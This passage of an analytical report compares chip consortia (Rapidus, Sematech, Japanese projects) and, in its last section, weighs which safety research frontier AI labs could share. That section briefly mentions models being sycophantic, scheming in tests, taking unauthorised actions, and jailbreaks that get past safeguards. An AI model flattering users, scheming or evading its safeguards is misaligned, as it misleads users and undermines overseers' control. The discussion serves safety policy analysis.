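- Rapidus is likely to become insolvent in the short or medium term despite efforts to improve the business.
- Its main managers are unable to work for a long period.
- It has falsified its accounts, broken the law, seriously breached a contract or lied to the government.

Even then, the government must first consult the company and conclude that this won't solve the problem. After the February investment, conversion would have raised the government's share of the votes to as much as 40%. Jiji Press' *Rapidus Gets 267.6 B. Yen in Public, Private Funds* (2026) said that a further 150 billion yen would raise this maximum to 60%. When the government made that investment in June, it kept its normal limit at 11.5% and raised only the emergency maximum to 60%, Jiji Press reported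 at the time.

With 60% of the votes, the government could replace the directors but would not have the two thirds that Japanese law requires for the biggest decisions, such as a merger. The advisers wanted the state to have two thirds in an emergency, or as near to it as possible. The government may reach that share by exchanging state-owned assets at the Chitose site for more Rapidus shares. At the share price paid so far, and with no new private money, assets worth about 100 billion yen would be enough.

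The government also holds a golden share, whose veto covers thirteen kinds of decision, including:

- closing the company, merging it or selling an important part of the business
- issuing new shares, or approving the transfer of existing ones
- buying shares in another company or setting up a subsidiary
- selling assets or signing contracts that involve the company's core technology, if this could seriously affect the business
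- appointing or dismissing directors, as long as some private shareholder has at least 5% of the votes

The advisers attached the 5% condition because they saw little danger of a hostile takeover when every private stake is small. The condition seems to be met at present, since a state limit of 11.5% implies that the largest private shareholder has about 10.5%. In slides published in April 2026, METI said the government would veto a decision if it would threaten economic security or the aims of its chip policy.

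These powers would be useful against a foreign buyer or a sale of technology. They would be much less useful if the engineering goes badly, because a veto only blocks decisions. A missed technical deadline triggers the emergency votes only if it also brings Rapidus close to insolvency. The government's main way to respond to engineering problems is through its funding. Parliament votes on the budget each year, and METI is supposed to check the company's progress before every payment and report to outside experts at least once every three months.

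Two professors quoted by the Asia Business Daily disagreed about the arrangement. Takeo Doi of Keio University said that joint public and private investment had often led to irresponsible management, and that it should be clear which side was in charge. Minoru Shimamoto of Hitotsubashi University thought that success would depend on the company's decisions, because a government can't control every aspect of management even when it takes the lead. Doi's worry seems more pressing, because if Rapidus fails, its managers can blame the government's conditions, and the government can point out that it had only 11.5% of the votes.

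### From a transistor to a factory

Rapidus started its trial production line in April 2025 and made its first 2-nanometre transistors there in July. METI reported that they worked. In this new type of transistor, the gate that switches the current on and off surrounds the channel that carries it. Koike didn't disclose how many working chips the first wafers had produced, according to Bloomberg's *Japan Inches Toward AI Goals With Rapidus' First Chip Prototype* (2025). The share of chips that work, called the yield, matters because a manufacturer pays for the whole wafer but can sell only the working chips.

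In December 2025 Rapidus gave early customers a trial version of its design kit, the rules and models engineers need to design a chip for a particular factory. METI wrote in April 2026 that research on the 2-nanometre process was going as planned.

By November 2026, there were reports that Rapidus was struggling to make working static memory (SRAM), the fast memory built into a processor. An SRAM cell usually has six transistors, which have to match closely, and a processor contains many millions of cells. In *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*, Shilov (2026) wrote that combining Rapidus's transistors into working memory cells appeared much harder than making the transistors. AiSeek's *Rapidus risks missing its March 2028 mass-production target after SRAM setback* (2026) cited people familiar with the project, who said that it had needed working cells by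 the summer to stay on schedule. The reports relied on unnamed sources. Rapidus answered that it was still working towards mass production in the second half of fiscal 2027 (October 2027 to March 2028) and that its research was confidential.

On 3 December Rapidus confirmed a delay to some of its chips. It still expects to start making standard 2-nanometre chips, for products such as cars and robots, in the second half of fiscal 2027. High-performance chips for AI data centres will follow in fiscal 2028 or later, according to Design & Reuse's *Japan's Rapidus delays full-scale AI chip production to 2028*. Rapidus's answer in November was therefore accurate but omitted the chips that customers wanted most.

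A Rapidus spokesperson blamed the delay in advanced chip production on rising demands from potential customers as AI advances, in a Reuters report summarised by 凤凰网科技's *日本“全村希望” Rapidus宣布推迟尖端芯片生产* (2026). According to the Global Times, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei gave the same reason but also reported that the memory cells' performance was well behind schedule and that Rapidus had problems with the technology for stable mass production. Both explanations could be true, because AI chips need a lot of fast memory and weak memory cells would make AI customers' demands harder to meet.

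The delay reverses the order of the business plan. In METI's *Rapidus株式会社の実施計画の概要*, Rapidus was to win orders for custom AI data-centre chips first and expand into cars and robots later. Starting with easier chips is sensible, and TSMC does the same. But Rapidus planned to reach positive operating cash flow by about fiscal 2029, and it will now have less time to earn money from AI chips before then.

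Competitors will also have more time to expand. TSMC began mass-producing 2-nanometre chips at the end of 2025, more than two years before Rapidus can start making its AI chips. Rapidus has estimated that supply of such chips will fall 10–30% short of demand in 2030, which would leave room for a newcomer. But TSMC reportedly plans three more factories for them in southern Taiwan, and Samsung may more than double the planned output of its Texas factory if it finds enough customers.

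### Who will buy the chips

When the government's advisers approved the plan in November 2025, no customer had made a firm commitment. By April 2026 Rapidus was talking to more than 60 companies, and about ten had reached the stage of rough price estimates, according to METI's *Rapidus株式会社の事業の進捗状況について* (2026). Koike expected some customers to make announcements in the second half of the year. *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) reported in July that Rapidus still had no committed customer for large volumes. In December the company's spokesperson was still calling the chip designers "potential customers".

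The government is trying to create some demand itself. It will pay Fujitsu and IBM Japan up to 76 billion yen to develop energy-efficient AI chips, which Rapidus is expected to manufacture, according to GMT8 Press' *The Japanese government will provide additional support of over 600 billion yen* (2026). Both companies own shares in Rapidus. Their orders would give Rapidus useful experience, but would be weak evidence that it can compete for unsubsidized customers.

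Owning shares in Rapidus does little to tie a customer to it, as Fujitsu has already shown. Fujitsu invested in February 2026, and in the same month the American chip designer Broadcom began shipping it 2-nanometre chips for its next server processor. Rapidus couldn't have made them because it had no commercial production. Fujitsu could hardly have waited two years for Rapidus, and other shareholders with products to launch will face the same choice.

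Owning shares gives a customer little reason to pay more. Suppose a company owns 5% of Rapidus and pays it 1 billion yen more than TSMC would charge for the same chips. At most 50 million yen of the extra comes back to the company through its shares. The company might still want a second supplier in case war or an earthquake stops production in Taiwan. But Rapidus would also be available to companies that hadn't invested, so each company can free ride by leaving the others to keep Rapidus in business, much as companies can free ride on each other's research.

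Shareholders that sell to Rapidus have a different conflict of interest. Dai Nippon Printing, for example, is a subcontractor on the state-funded research. A supplier with a small stake gains more from a large order than it loses as a shareholder if Rapidus overpays, so it is unlikely to press Rapidus to cut costs. This problem was worse at MITI's aircraft company of the 1960s, because its suppliers were guaranteed a profit, while most of Rapidus's suppliers have to compete for orders.

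### Compared with a consortium

Rapidus has one advantage over all the consortia, because observers will eventually be able to judge its success by its yield, price and customer orders. Its single management also helps, since Koike could put standard chips first without asking 32 companies to agree. Sematech, by contrast, lost three members after it changed its programme.

But Rapidus shares less because it has a product to sell. Its process is valuable only if competitors don't have it, so the government requires measures against leaks and can veto important contracts over core technology. Japanese equipment makers may learn from working with the factory, and engineers may take their skills to other companies. Apart from this, the public is paying for knowledge that will mostly stay in one firm, unlike the results of the VLSI project's wafer research. Rapidus is also trying only one approach,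 so if customers turn out to prefer low prices to speed, no other member is trying a different kind of factory.

The state would also find it much harder to stop paying. Congress could end Sematech's subsidy and leave the members to continue the research, but Rapidus has no commercial income and its private shareholders are not obliged to invest more. If the government stopped now, the company would probably close and the state would lose most of its 2.6 trillion yen. Closure would also hurt Hokkaido, where Rapidus employs about 950 people and more than 2,000 construction workers were on the site each day in early 2026. The industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, has called Rapidus a national endeavour that "cannot afford to fail", in METI's *Press Conference by Minister Akazawa (Excerpt)* (2026), which gives managers less reason to fear missing a deadline.

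The government's own stress tests had a similar weakness. Its advisers considered slow improvements in yield, falling prices and lost customers. They concluded that in these cases Rapidus would need more money, but could still start production and become profitable if the public and private sectors provided that money. They didn't say how bad the results would have to be before the government should give up.

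Private shareholders can't leave easily either. Rapidus doesn't plan to list its shares on a stock exchange until about fiscal 2031, and until then a company that wants to sell needs a buyer and approval for the transfer. So the government can't treat departures as a warning, as Sematech's officials once proposed. A bank's refusal to lend could be a warning, but if the state guarantees the loans, the government will learn little from banks' willingness to lend. It would learn much more from a large order by a company that receives no subsidy and owns no Rapidus shares.

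## What the measurements of consortia show

A research consortium, unlike Rapidus, sells nothing, so economists have looked for its effects in its members' accounts, patents and share prices. They have to estimate what those firms would have done without the consortium, which is hard because firms that join usually differ from those that don't.

### Sematech and research spending

Irwin and Klenow tested which of the two reasons for joint research, coordination or sharing, better explained Sematech. Under what they call the commitment hypothesis, members used it to fund research that each would otherwise have neglected. Their total research spending should have risen, but by no more than the 1% of sales they paid in dues. Under the sharing hypothesis, their spending should have fallen, because they avoided duplicating one another's work.

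They measure a firm's "effective research", meaning the knowledge it gets from its own research and Sematech's together, as

REᵢ = RIᵢ + (1 + λ)θᵢS

RIᵢ is firm i's spending on its own research, and S is the members' combined payments to Sematech. The government adds λ dollars for each dollar the members pay, so λ is 1 when it matches their payments. θᵢ is the value to firm i of a dollar of Sematech's research, relative to a dollar of the firm's own research.

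Suppose fourteen firms each spend 100 on research, then join Sematech and pay dues of 10. With matching public money, Sematech has 280 to spend. If θ is 0.1, this research is worth 28 to each member. Each can therefore cut its own research from 100 to 72 and know as much as before. Including dues, its spending falls from 100 to 82.

Irwin and Klenow used the accounts of 71 American firms from 1970 to 1993, a total of 689 annual observations. The sample included only six of Sematech's fourteen members: Intel, Texas Instruments, AMD, National Semiconductor, Micron and LSI Logic. It was limited to firms whose main business was semiconductors, which excluded IBM and AT&T.

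Sematech members' research spending rose from 10.5% of sales before 1988 to 11.4% afterwards, while other firms' rose from 7.4% to 11.3%. After allowing for lasting differences between firms, their ages and industry-wide changes, Irwin and Klenow estimated that members spent 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points less of their sales on research than they would have without Sematech. A reduction of 1.4 points was equivalent to about $300 million in 1991.

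| Outcome | Prediction if members funded neglected research | Prediction if members avoided duplication | Estimated effect on members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research spending | Rises by up to 1% of sales | Falls | Falls by 1.0–1.8% of sales |
| Profit | Falls at first, then rises | Rises at once, by as much as research spending falls | Rises by 5–7% of sales, or 2–5% of assets |
| Investment | Rises as equipment improves | No clear prediction | Small rise that could be chance |
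| Growth in output per worker | Speeds up | No change | Too imprecise to tell |

The fall in research spending fits the sharing hypothesis. The rise in profit fits less well. Savings on research should have raised profit by about 1.4% of sales, but the actual rise was several times that, so something else must have raised these firms' profits.

The $300 million is also suspiciously large. It covers only the six members in the sample, while Sematech's whole budget was about $200 million. Each dollar Sematech spent would have had to replace about 30 cents of research at each of the six. Two of them, LSI Logic and Micron, left in 1992, which would be strange if they were saving that much. Irwin and Klenow asked all fourteen members, and five answered. Three said Sematech hadn't changed their total research spending, and two said it had let them spend less.

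### Flamm and Wang's second look

Flamm and Wang ran some of the original data through a later version of the same software and couldn't reproduce many of the published results. The article had swapped its results for research as a share of sales with those for research as a share of assets. When they counted every firm equally, they found a fall of 0.01 percentage points instead of the published 1.04, but they matched the published fall of 1.53 points when they gave larger firms more weight.

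Flamm and Wang also objected to the comparison group. Of the 71 firms, 33 didn't manufacture integrated circuits: ten only designed them, eleven made simple parts such as single transistors, and twelve weren't directly involved in making semiconductors. The six Sematech members in the sample were all large chipmakers with many products, and only five of the other firms were like them. When Flamm and Wang compared the members with similar firms only, they still estimated a fall, but it could easily have been due to chance.

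Flamm and Wang added 46 firms and extended the period to 1998, but the extra data didn't settle the matter. Their estimates of Sematech's immediate effect ranged from a rise of 1.2 points to a fall of 6.5, depending on which firms they included and how they weighted them. Research spending by equipment and materials suppliers that worked with Sematech seemed to rise slightly, but that estimate was also too imprecise to rule out no effect.

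They concluded overall that Sematech probably reduced members' research spending somewhat. That seems right, since most of the weighted estimates show a reduction, but the $300 million figure deserves little confidence. A reduction also doesn't establish that members were avoiding duplication. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, when spillovers are low, firms that coordinate their research spend less and also learn less.

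Klenow criticized the subsidy more bluntly in Reason's *No Thanks For Sharing* than in his article, saying that Sematech "is not worth the government money put into it." But if his estimate were correct, $100 million a year of public money would have helped to save $300 million. The subsidy would then have been wasteful only if the firms would have formed Sematech without it, and his data can't show whether they would have.

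### What members and investors thought it was worth

Another way to value a consortium is to ask its members. Link, Teece and Finan calculated the return that members earned on a sample of Sematech projects completed by April 1993. As Flamm and Wang explain, members had never kept consistent records of what they gained, so their answers were partly guesswork. When a company wouldn't guess, the researchers counted its benefit as zero. The estimates were therefore probably too low, though companies that did guess could have guessed too high. The researchers didn't try to estimate the return to the country.

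Few people have attempted such calculations. *Quantifying the private returns to collaborative research* (Link and Finan, 1997) reports that consortium managers and member companies expected such evaluations to lack rigour. Sematech should have been one of the easier consortia to evaluate, because about 80% of its research money supported projects meant to give usable results within one to three years, according to *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*.

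Some of the figures that members and managers gave are very large. Irwin and Klenow cite a 1992 report that Intel believed it had saved $200–300 million through better production, in return for about $17 million a year. Nearly 20 years after Sematech's founding, one of its strategists claimed that members earned 540% a year on their investment, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *SEMATECH's collaborative model*. A consortium that needs to keep its members paying has a reason to estimate their returns generously. Intel's estimate could also easily include savings from improvements that its own engineers would have made without Sematech.

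Horrigan, in a 1996 doctoral dissertation that Flamm and Wang summarise, studied how share prices moved when Sematech announced technical results, rather than relying on what people said. Shares rose strongly for members that both made chips and used them in their own products, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, but hardly moved for companies that mainly sold chips, such as Intel and AMD. Firms outside Sematech also appeared to gain.

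This pattern makes economic sense because price competition passes much of any saving on to chip buyers, while a company that uses its own chips keeps the saving. Non-members could gain by buying cheaper chips or, after a few months, the improved machines.

Share prices are a noisy measure, though, especially for a company like IBM, whose value depended on so much else that a Sematech announcement should barely have moved its share price. Investors might also have expected the results, in which case share prices already reflected them. Still, Horrigan's findings are a further reason to doubt that Sematech caused the rise in profits that Irwin and Klenow found, because he would have expected the shares of the six members they studied to move little.

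### Did Sematech rescue American chipmaking?

American chipmakers recovered in the years after Sematech began, and some people gave the consortium much of the credit. One member told Irwin and Klenow that it was "a key ingredient in the resurgence of the U.S. industry". The National Academies say more generally that cooperative research pooled expertise, lowered costs and spread knowledge through the industry.

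The timing weakens the stronger claim. Profits in the American industry began to recover in 1988, when Sematech was a few months old and had no full-time leadership. Research usually takes at least a year to affect productivity, and Sematech spent its first two years on a factory programme that it then largely abandoned. Members' profits also stayed at about 28% of assets after 1988, while other firms' profits rose slightly, from 17.6% to 19%.

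Irwin and Klenow think three other causes may explain most of the recovery. The dollar fell sharply, which made American chips cheaper abroad and Japanese chips more expensive in the United States. The 1986 trade agreement with Japan limited competition from Japanese firms. Microprocessors, the chips that run a computer's programs, also became more important relative to memory chips. Intel led in microprocessors, while Japan was strongest in memory.

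When Samsung and other Korean chipmakers entered the memory chip business, they took sales mainly from Japanese firms, because most American companies had already left it. This helps explain why the United States overtook Japan again, but not why American firms' own sales and profits grew. Anyone who measures the American recovery by comparing the two countries' market shares will therefore credit American policy with some of the effect of Korean competition.

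There is better evidence that Sematech helped the equipment makers. Executives of member companies told GAO that they had begun to buy more American machines because of it. That helped the suppliers and perhaps the Defense Department, but it gave American chipmakers only a short lead over Japanese ones. Sematech therefore probably contributed to the recovery without being its main cause. Nobody has measured how much it contributed.

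### Japan's consortia

One consortium is a very small sample. Branstetter and Sakakibara collected data on nearly every company consortium that the Japanese government helped set up from 1980 to 1992, and had usable data on about 145. That period covers the Fifth Generation years but not the VLSI project. Officials at the Japanese Patent Office identified the types of patent that matched each consortium's goals, so the researchers could compare members' patenting in those fields, before and after the consortium began, with that of similar firms that hadn't joined.

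Members and outsiders both patented more once a consortium started. Outsiders may have learned from the members, or the government may have picked fields that were growing anyway. Members' patenting rose further, but the estimated size of their advantage depends heavily on the method. In a simpler comparison that adjusted for earlier patenting, members applied for about 60% more patents than outsiders in the year the consortium started. That is too soon for joint research to have produced much, so at least part of this gap probably reflects the kind of firm that joins. In a stricter test that removed lasting differences between firms and between projects, the advantage was only about 5%.

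By the simpler comparison, members' advantage had fallen to about 14% by the eighth year, then jumped to 86% in the ninth. Half of the consortia ended between their fourth and eighth years. Before 1990, a rule meant to share results more widely required many patents from joint research to go to the consortium instead of the company that made the invention. Branstetter and Sakakibara suspect that companies held good ideas back until the consortium ended so they could own the patents themselves. If so, the rule delayed the results. Another possible explanation is that members needed a few years to build on what they had learned.

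### Which designs did best

The most useful part of the Japanese work compares consortia with one another. Many companies joined several consortia, so Branstetter and Sakakibara could compare how the same company did in each.

The most reliable result was that companies did better in consortia whose members worked on similar technology. The study measured similarity by how closely members' patents overlapped in subject, on a scale from 0 to 1, and treated this overlap as a sign of how much members could learn from each other. In the strictest test, an increase of 0.2, roughly the typical difference between consortia, was associated with about 25% more American patents.

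**Competing products.** The measure of competition was how often consortium members sold in the same markets, out of 591 product markets. Consortia of close competitors did worse in the simpler tests. In the strictest test the effect was still negative but could have been due to chance, and in a smaller sample it was positive. Market-share data are crude for large companies with hundreds of products, which may have hidden a real effect.

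In a survey, research managers rated how basic each project's research was on a five-point scale. Each half point towards basic research was associated with about 35% more patents. Projects that managers described as centrally run did no better or worse than the others.

The size of a consortium's budget had surprisingly little effect, and Branstetter and Sakakibara conclude that design matters more. They acknowledge, however, that they had to guess how each budget was divided among members and years. If they guessed badly, budgets would appear to matter less than they really did.

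The result for basic research also needs some caution. The difference between designs is much larger than the 5% average benefit of joining a consortium. Consortia doing basic research may have been in younger fields, where companies' patenting would have grown faster anyway. Patents are also a poor guide to whether anyone used the research. The Fifth Generation project's research was among the most basic done by a government consortium, and its member companies found few uses for the results.

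### Ventures that lost money

A later American programme, the Advanced Technology Program, provides evidence on sales. It paid half the cost of companies' joint research in return for detailed reports. *The Structure and Performance of U.S. Research Joint Ventures* (Adams and Link, 2017) used a 2004 survey of 397 participants in 142 ventures that began between 1991 and 2001. Almost everyone answered because the programme required it.

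About four fifths of the participants had earned nothing from new products. Total revenue to date was 9% of the ventures' original budgets. To recover all the money spent, including what companies had added later, the ventures would have needed future revenue of about thirteen times what they had earned so far. For the older ventures, begun by 1995, the multiple was still almost nine.

Adams and Link blame rivalry between the companies, which did the research together but developed products separately, so they couldn't combine their skills at the stage that could earn money. Nearly a third said they had failed to protect new inventions from the venture. Few participants named a competitor as their most important partner, but partners could become competitors once they had the same technology to sell. Adams and Link recommend pairing suppliers with their customers, since both gain when a product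 succeeds.

The sales figures are a harsh test of research that was meant to be too early or too risky for companies to do alone. They leave out savings in production, which were Sematech's purpose, and include no comparison with companies that did similar research by themselves, many of which would also have lost money. The participants had also put in about a dollar of extra money for every dollar from the government, which suggests that they expected more than the sales figures showed in 2004.

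The recommendation fits the history. The VLSI project's wafer research and Sematech's later programme both worked through suppliers, and participants valued these parts most.

### Evidence of collusion

All of these studies measure benefits to members, but members also benefit if joint research helps them keep prices up. Economists can rarely observe a secret agreement to do this, so they have looked for its side effects.

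Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts (2010), in *Collusion through Joint R&D*, used market shares to look for signs of collusion. If two of four identical firms start a research venture that lowers their costs, they sell more and their combined share rises above 50%. If they use the venture to collude, they sell less to raise the price, the other two sell more, and the pair's share falls. For example, if the price is 100 minus total output and each firm's unit cost is 20, cutting the two firms' costs to 15 raises their share to 58%, while collusion with no cost saving lowers it to 33%. If they do both, their share is 39% and the price rises from 36 to about 39, so buyers are worse off even though the research cut costs.

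This test was applied to ventures registered under the 1984 National Cooperative Research Act. On average, joining a venture had no clear effect on a firm's market share. Ventures between firms that didn't compete raised members' shares. Among direct competitors, shares tended to fall, and the fall became statistically significant when firms formed a large network by belonging to several ventures at once. The threshold for concern was a network that included about 18% of a firm's direct competitors.

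Any consortium of an industry's leading firms would be far above 18%. But that figure is an average across many industries, so it can't show whether a particular consortium is colluding. Firms may also join consortia because they are already losing market share, as Sematech's founders were, though Duso and colleagues tried to correct for this. Their test also needs outsiders for comparison, so it could miss collusion in an industry where every firm joined, because market shares might not change.

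Sovinsky studied what happened after the Justice Department made it easier, in 1993, for a company to escape prosecution by reporting a cartel it belonged to. The change made collusion riskier, since any partner might confess first, but it didn't make joint research less useful. If firms joined ventures only for the research, the change shouldn't have affected whether they joined. Sovinsky estimates that it cut the probability of joining a venture by 41% among computer and chip makers, 34% in telecommunications and 33% in oil refining.

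This is fairly strong evidence that some firms were attracted partly by the chance to collude. It doesn't mean that 41% of chip ventures were cartels. Honest firms may also have become more nervous about meeting competitors, and the estimate for computer and chip makers ranged from 21% to 90% depending on how Sovinsky defined the market. She mentions Sematech as an example of a venture between rivals but doesn't accuse its members of fixing prices.

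The two studies use different methods but reach similar conclusions. Suetens (2008), which both studies cite, also found in laboratory experiments that cooperating on research makes it easier to collude on prices. So the antitrust agencies have some reason to be suspicious of joint research, particularly when the same competitors meet in one venture after another.

### Measuring shared progress

Governments set up consortia to achieve shared progress, but none of these studies measures it directly. Sematech had technical targets, which The Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH (1989) lists as factory-scale production with 0.8-micron lines in 1989, 0.5 microns from 1990, and finally world leadership. Clark McFadden told the National Research Council that Sematech had met its technology goals. But meeting a target isn't necessarily progress, since Sematech reached 0.8 microns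 three years after private companies had begun selling such chips.

A better definition would be that members reach a technical result sooner, or at lower cost, than they would have alone, counting public money as part of the cost. Suppose the strongest member of a consortium would take 24 months alone to get a new process working well, and the weakest would take 36.

| Months with the consortium: strongest member | Weakest member | What happened |
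|---|---|---|
| 24 | 26 | Knowledge spread, but the best firm got no further |
| 18 | 20 | Everyone advanced |
| 27 | 27 | The weakest caught up at the strongest firm's expense |

Only the middle row describes shared progress in the full sense. The outcome in the first row might still justify a consortium, especially if the government wants several capable suppliers. A given patent count or a fall in research spending could occur in any of the three cases.

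Firms can collect the data for such a measure. Sematech's members exchanged about 50 measures of their factories' performance, but the studies of Sematech described here relied on company accounts, surveys and share prices. An evaluator would also need the same measures from firms outside the consortium, and from both groups before the consortium began. A government could require members to supply their measures as a condition of funding, much as the Advanced Technology Program required its participants to answer surveys.

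None of this evidence shows whether a merger would have done better. Duso and colleagues describe a 2007 study by Gugler and Siebert that compared mergers with research ventures and found no difference in their effects on market shares. This seems to be the closest anyone has come, but the study compares firms that chose to merge with firms that chose to cooperate, and market shares are a poor measure of how much the firms learned. No study could directly compare a consortium with a merger of the same firms, because the same firms can't do both at once. The nearest substitute would be to compare similar groups of firms that merged or formed a consortium for reasons unrelated to their prospects, such as a court ruling that blocked one merger and allowed another.

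## Which research frontier AI labs could share

The chip consortia did well with research on wafers and machines, which every member needed and few sold. Frontier AI labs would have to find similar research. But while everyone in Sematech wanted chips to improve faster, many people in AI worry that models are already improving too fast. A joint project could therefore do harm by making every lab's models more capable, even if it pleased all its members.

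Three questions help identify which research the labs could share. Does the research give a lab's products an advantage? Do rivals benefit from it anyway, through published papers or employees who change jobs? Would sharing it also speed up progress in capabilities, meaning what models can do? The answers below are judgements, and some will change with the technology.

| Kind of work | Product advantage? | Do rivals benefit anyway? | Does sharing speed up capabilities? | Could labs share it? |
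|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | Little | Partly | Little | Yes |
| Incident reports | Little | Only if the incident becomes public | Little | Yes, with legal protection |
| Security threats | Little | Rarely in time | Little | Yes, in private |
| Interpretability tools | Some | Mostly | Somewhat | Mostly |
| Alignment methods | Often large | Partly | Often | Case by case |
| Training data | Large | Partly, by copying a model's answers | Yes | Only examples made for safety |
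| Training recipes | Large | Slowly | Yes | No |
| Computing clusters | Large | No | Yes, if labs train models on them | Only a separate one for safety research |

Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, such as making a biological weapon. Customers don't choose a model for the quality of its maker's tests, so a lab loses little by sharing them. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, has 322 questions about practical problems in virus research. The biosecurity group SecureBio developed it with a grant from a fund that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies support, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). Scores are more sensitive than questions, because rivals can use them to judge how good an unreleased model is.

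Incident reports describe what went wrong, such as a model taking an unauthorised action. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes formal reports to a government, which usually follow a serious incident, from the voluntary exchange of near misses and warning signs. The Forum argues that companies will share less if taking part in an exchange can trigger a legal duty to report. That is probably true, but the companies also have an interest in saying so, since an exchange without that duty keeps near misses away from regulators.

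Security information loses its value fastest. A jailbreak is a repeatable way to get a model to do things its safeguards should prevent, and someone who finds one may try it on several companies' models. A warning helps only if it arrives quickly and attackers don't see it, so warnings suit a permanent private channel better than a research programme with yearly plans.

Interpretability tools help researchers work out what is happening inside a model. A lab can use a shared tool on its own model without showing the model to anyone. But a tool that finds the cause of dangerous behaviour might also find the cause of ordinary mistakes, and fixing those improves the product.

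Training recipes are the choices a lab makes about how to train a model, such as which data to use and in what order. Like chip design, they are too close to the product to share. They are also easier to copy than a chip process, because a rival with enough computing power can try a new recipe without rebuilding a factory.

Rivals can already get some of the value of a lab's training data through distillation, or training one model on another's answers. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, told Congress that this transfers a model's abilities but not its safeguards (Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). Distillation also makes tests and incident reports riskier to share than they look, because a long record of a strong model solving a hard problem is good training data. A consortium could reduce this risk by sharing only short extracts.

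Two labs can use the same test at once, but not the same chips. Sharing a computing cluster therefore saves money only if some of it would otherwise sit idle. A joint cluster big enough to train a frontier model would also be hard to keep separate from the members' products. A smaller one, reserved for safety research, would be easier to agree on.

### Training on human feedback

Alignment methods, which train models to do what their developers and users intend, are the hardest to classify. The best-known one is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to give each answer a score r. The usual formula for the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

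1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores therefore mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means a 73% chance. The developers then train the first model to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before. Without the penalty, the first model tends to produce answers that the reward model overrates.

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind jointly published a method for reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017, as a way to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down. In one experiment, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human judgements. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small language model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. ChatGPT, released later that year, also used the method.

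This safety method turned out to be very valuable commercially. Critics think that publishing it helped start the commercial race in AI. Defenders of publication reply that companies would soon have found the method anyway, because they all wanted models that follow instructions, and that later safety research has built on it. People also disagree about how much safety it provides. Human judges tend to reward answers that please them, which can make a model sycophantic, meaning it flatters users or agrees with them when they are wrong.

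The same difficulty has come up with newer methods. OpenAI (2025) wrote that its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, tended to do best across a set of safety tests. But in tests for scheming, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 did worse with reasoning switched on than off. Still, if OpenAI had given rivals its method for training reasoning, their models might have become harder to misuse but also considerably more capable.

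A consortium's money would do more good on methods that make models safer without making them more useful than on methods labs would adopt anyway, since a lab has little commercial reason to pay for the first kind on its own. Labs would certainly have adopted training on human feedback even if it did nothing for safety, so it didn't need a consortium to spread it. When a method makes models both safer and more useful, the lab that owns it could share the test that reveals the safety problem immediately, and the method itself after a year or so. Even this would help rivals, because they will look harder for a solution once they know one exists.

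### What labs already do together

The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 all six signed an agreement to exchange information about weaknesses in their models, threats from attackers, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum and its members' experts and lawyers took about a year to settle what the agreement would cover, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

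Members may use what they receive only for safety and security. For instance, they can use it to create training examples that fix a known safety problem, but not to improve a product generally. This seems hard to enforce once an engineer has read about an idea. The full agreement isn't public, as a commenter pointed out in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders can't tell whether it includes penalties. The commenter thought private channels could still be valuable, because labs might show each other safety research they would hesitate to publish.

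By February 2026 members of the Frontier Model Forum had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, improved safety procedures and information about security flaws, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum credits the exchange with concrete improvements at member companies but doesn't describe them.

In the autumn of 2026, the Frontier Model Forum released a common method for rating jailbreaks that could help with cyberattacks. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* bases the rating on how much ability a jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it covers, and how easily people could discover and use it. This should help labs decide what to fix first. The Forum still has to check whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings.

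All this is useful but small in scale. The Forum's revenue was $3 million in its 2025 financial year, while Sematech spent about $200 million a year. A separate fund, which paid for the virology test, awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and $5.2 million to 11 in its second. The members exchange information and pay outsiders to do research, but have no joint laboratory.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models, without either having to reveal how it had built its models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public API, and both companies relaxed some safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

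OpenAI found that the Claude models were very good at protecting secret instructions but worse than its own reasoning models at resisting jailbreaks. In tests designed to catch made-up facts, Claude declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models declined fewer and made up more facts. Anthropic found no serious misalignment in OpenAI's models, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more likely than o3 to help with misuse (Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025)).

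These comparisons are rough. People had written some of OpenAI's prompts while attacking particular models, so the prompts could easily miss weaknesses peculiar to Claude. An automatic grader also graded some answers incorrectly. And OpenAI had released GPT-5 by the time the results came out in late August. A consortium could fix the first two problems with common tests and graders. It could fix the third only by testing models before their release, which would require much more trust.

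Researchers at rival labs also write papers together. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on 3 December 2026, introduces a way to measure which pressures in training make a model's traits, including dangerous ones, more common. This is the kind of basic research that did best in Branstetter and Sakakibara's data. Four of the paper's authors work at Apollo, which tests AI models for safety, and one each at OpenAI, Anthropic and the research group Redwood. But a note with the paper attributes the wider research agenda to Apollo's authors alone, so the paper is a collaboration between individuals more than a commitment by their employers.

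### The planned standards authority

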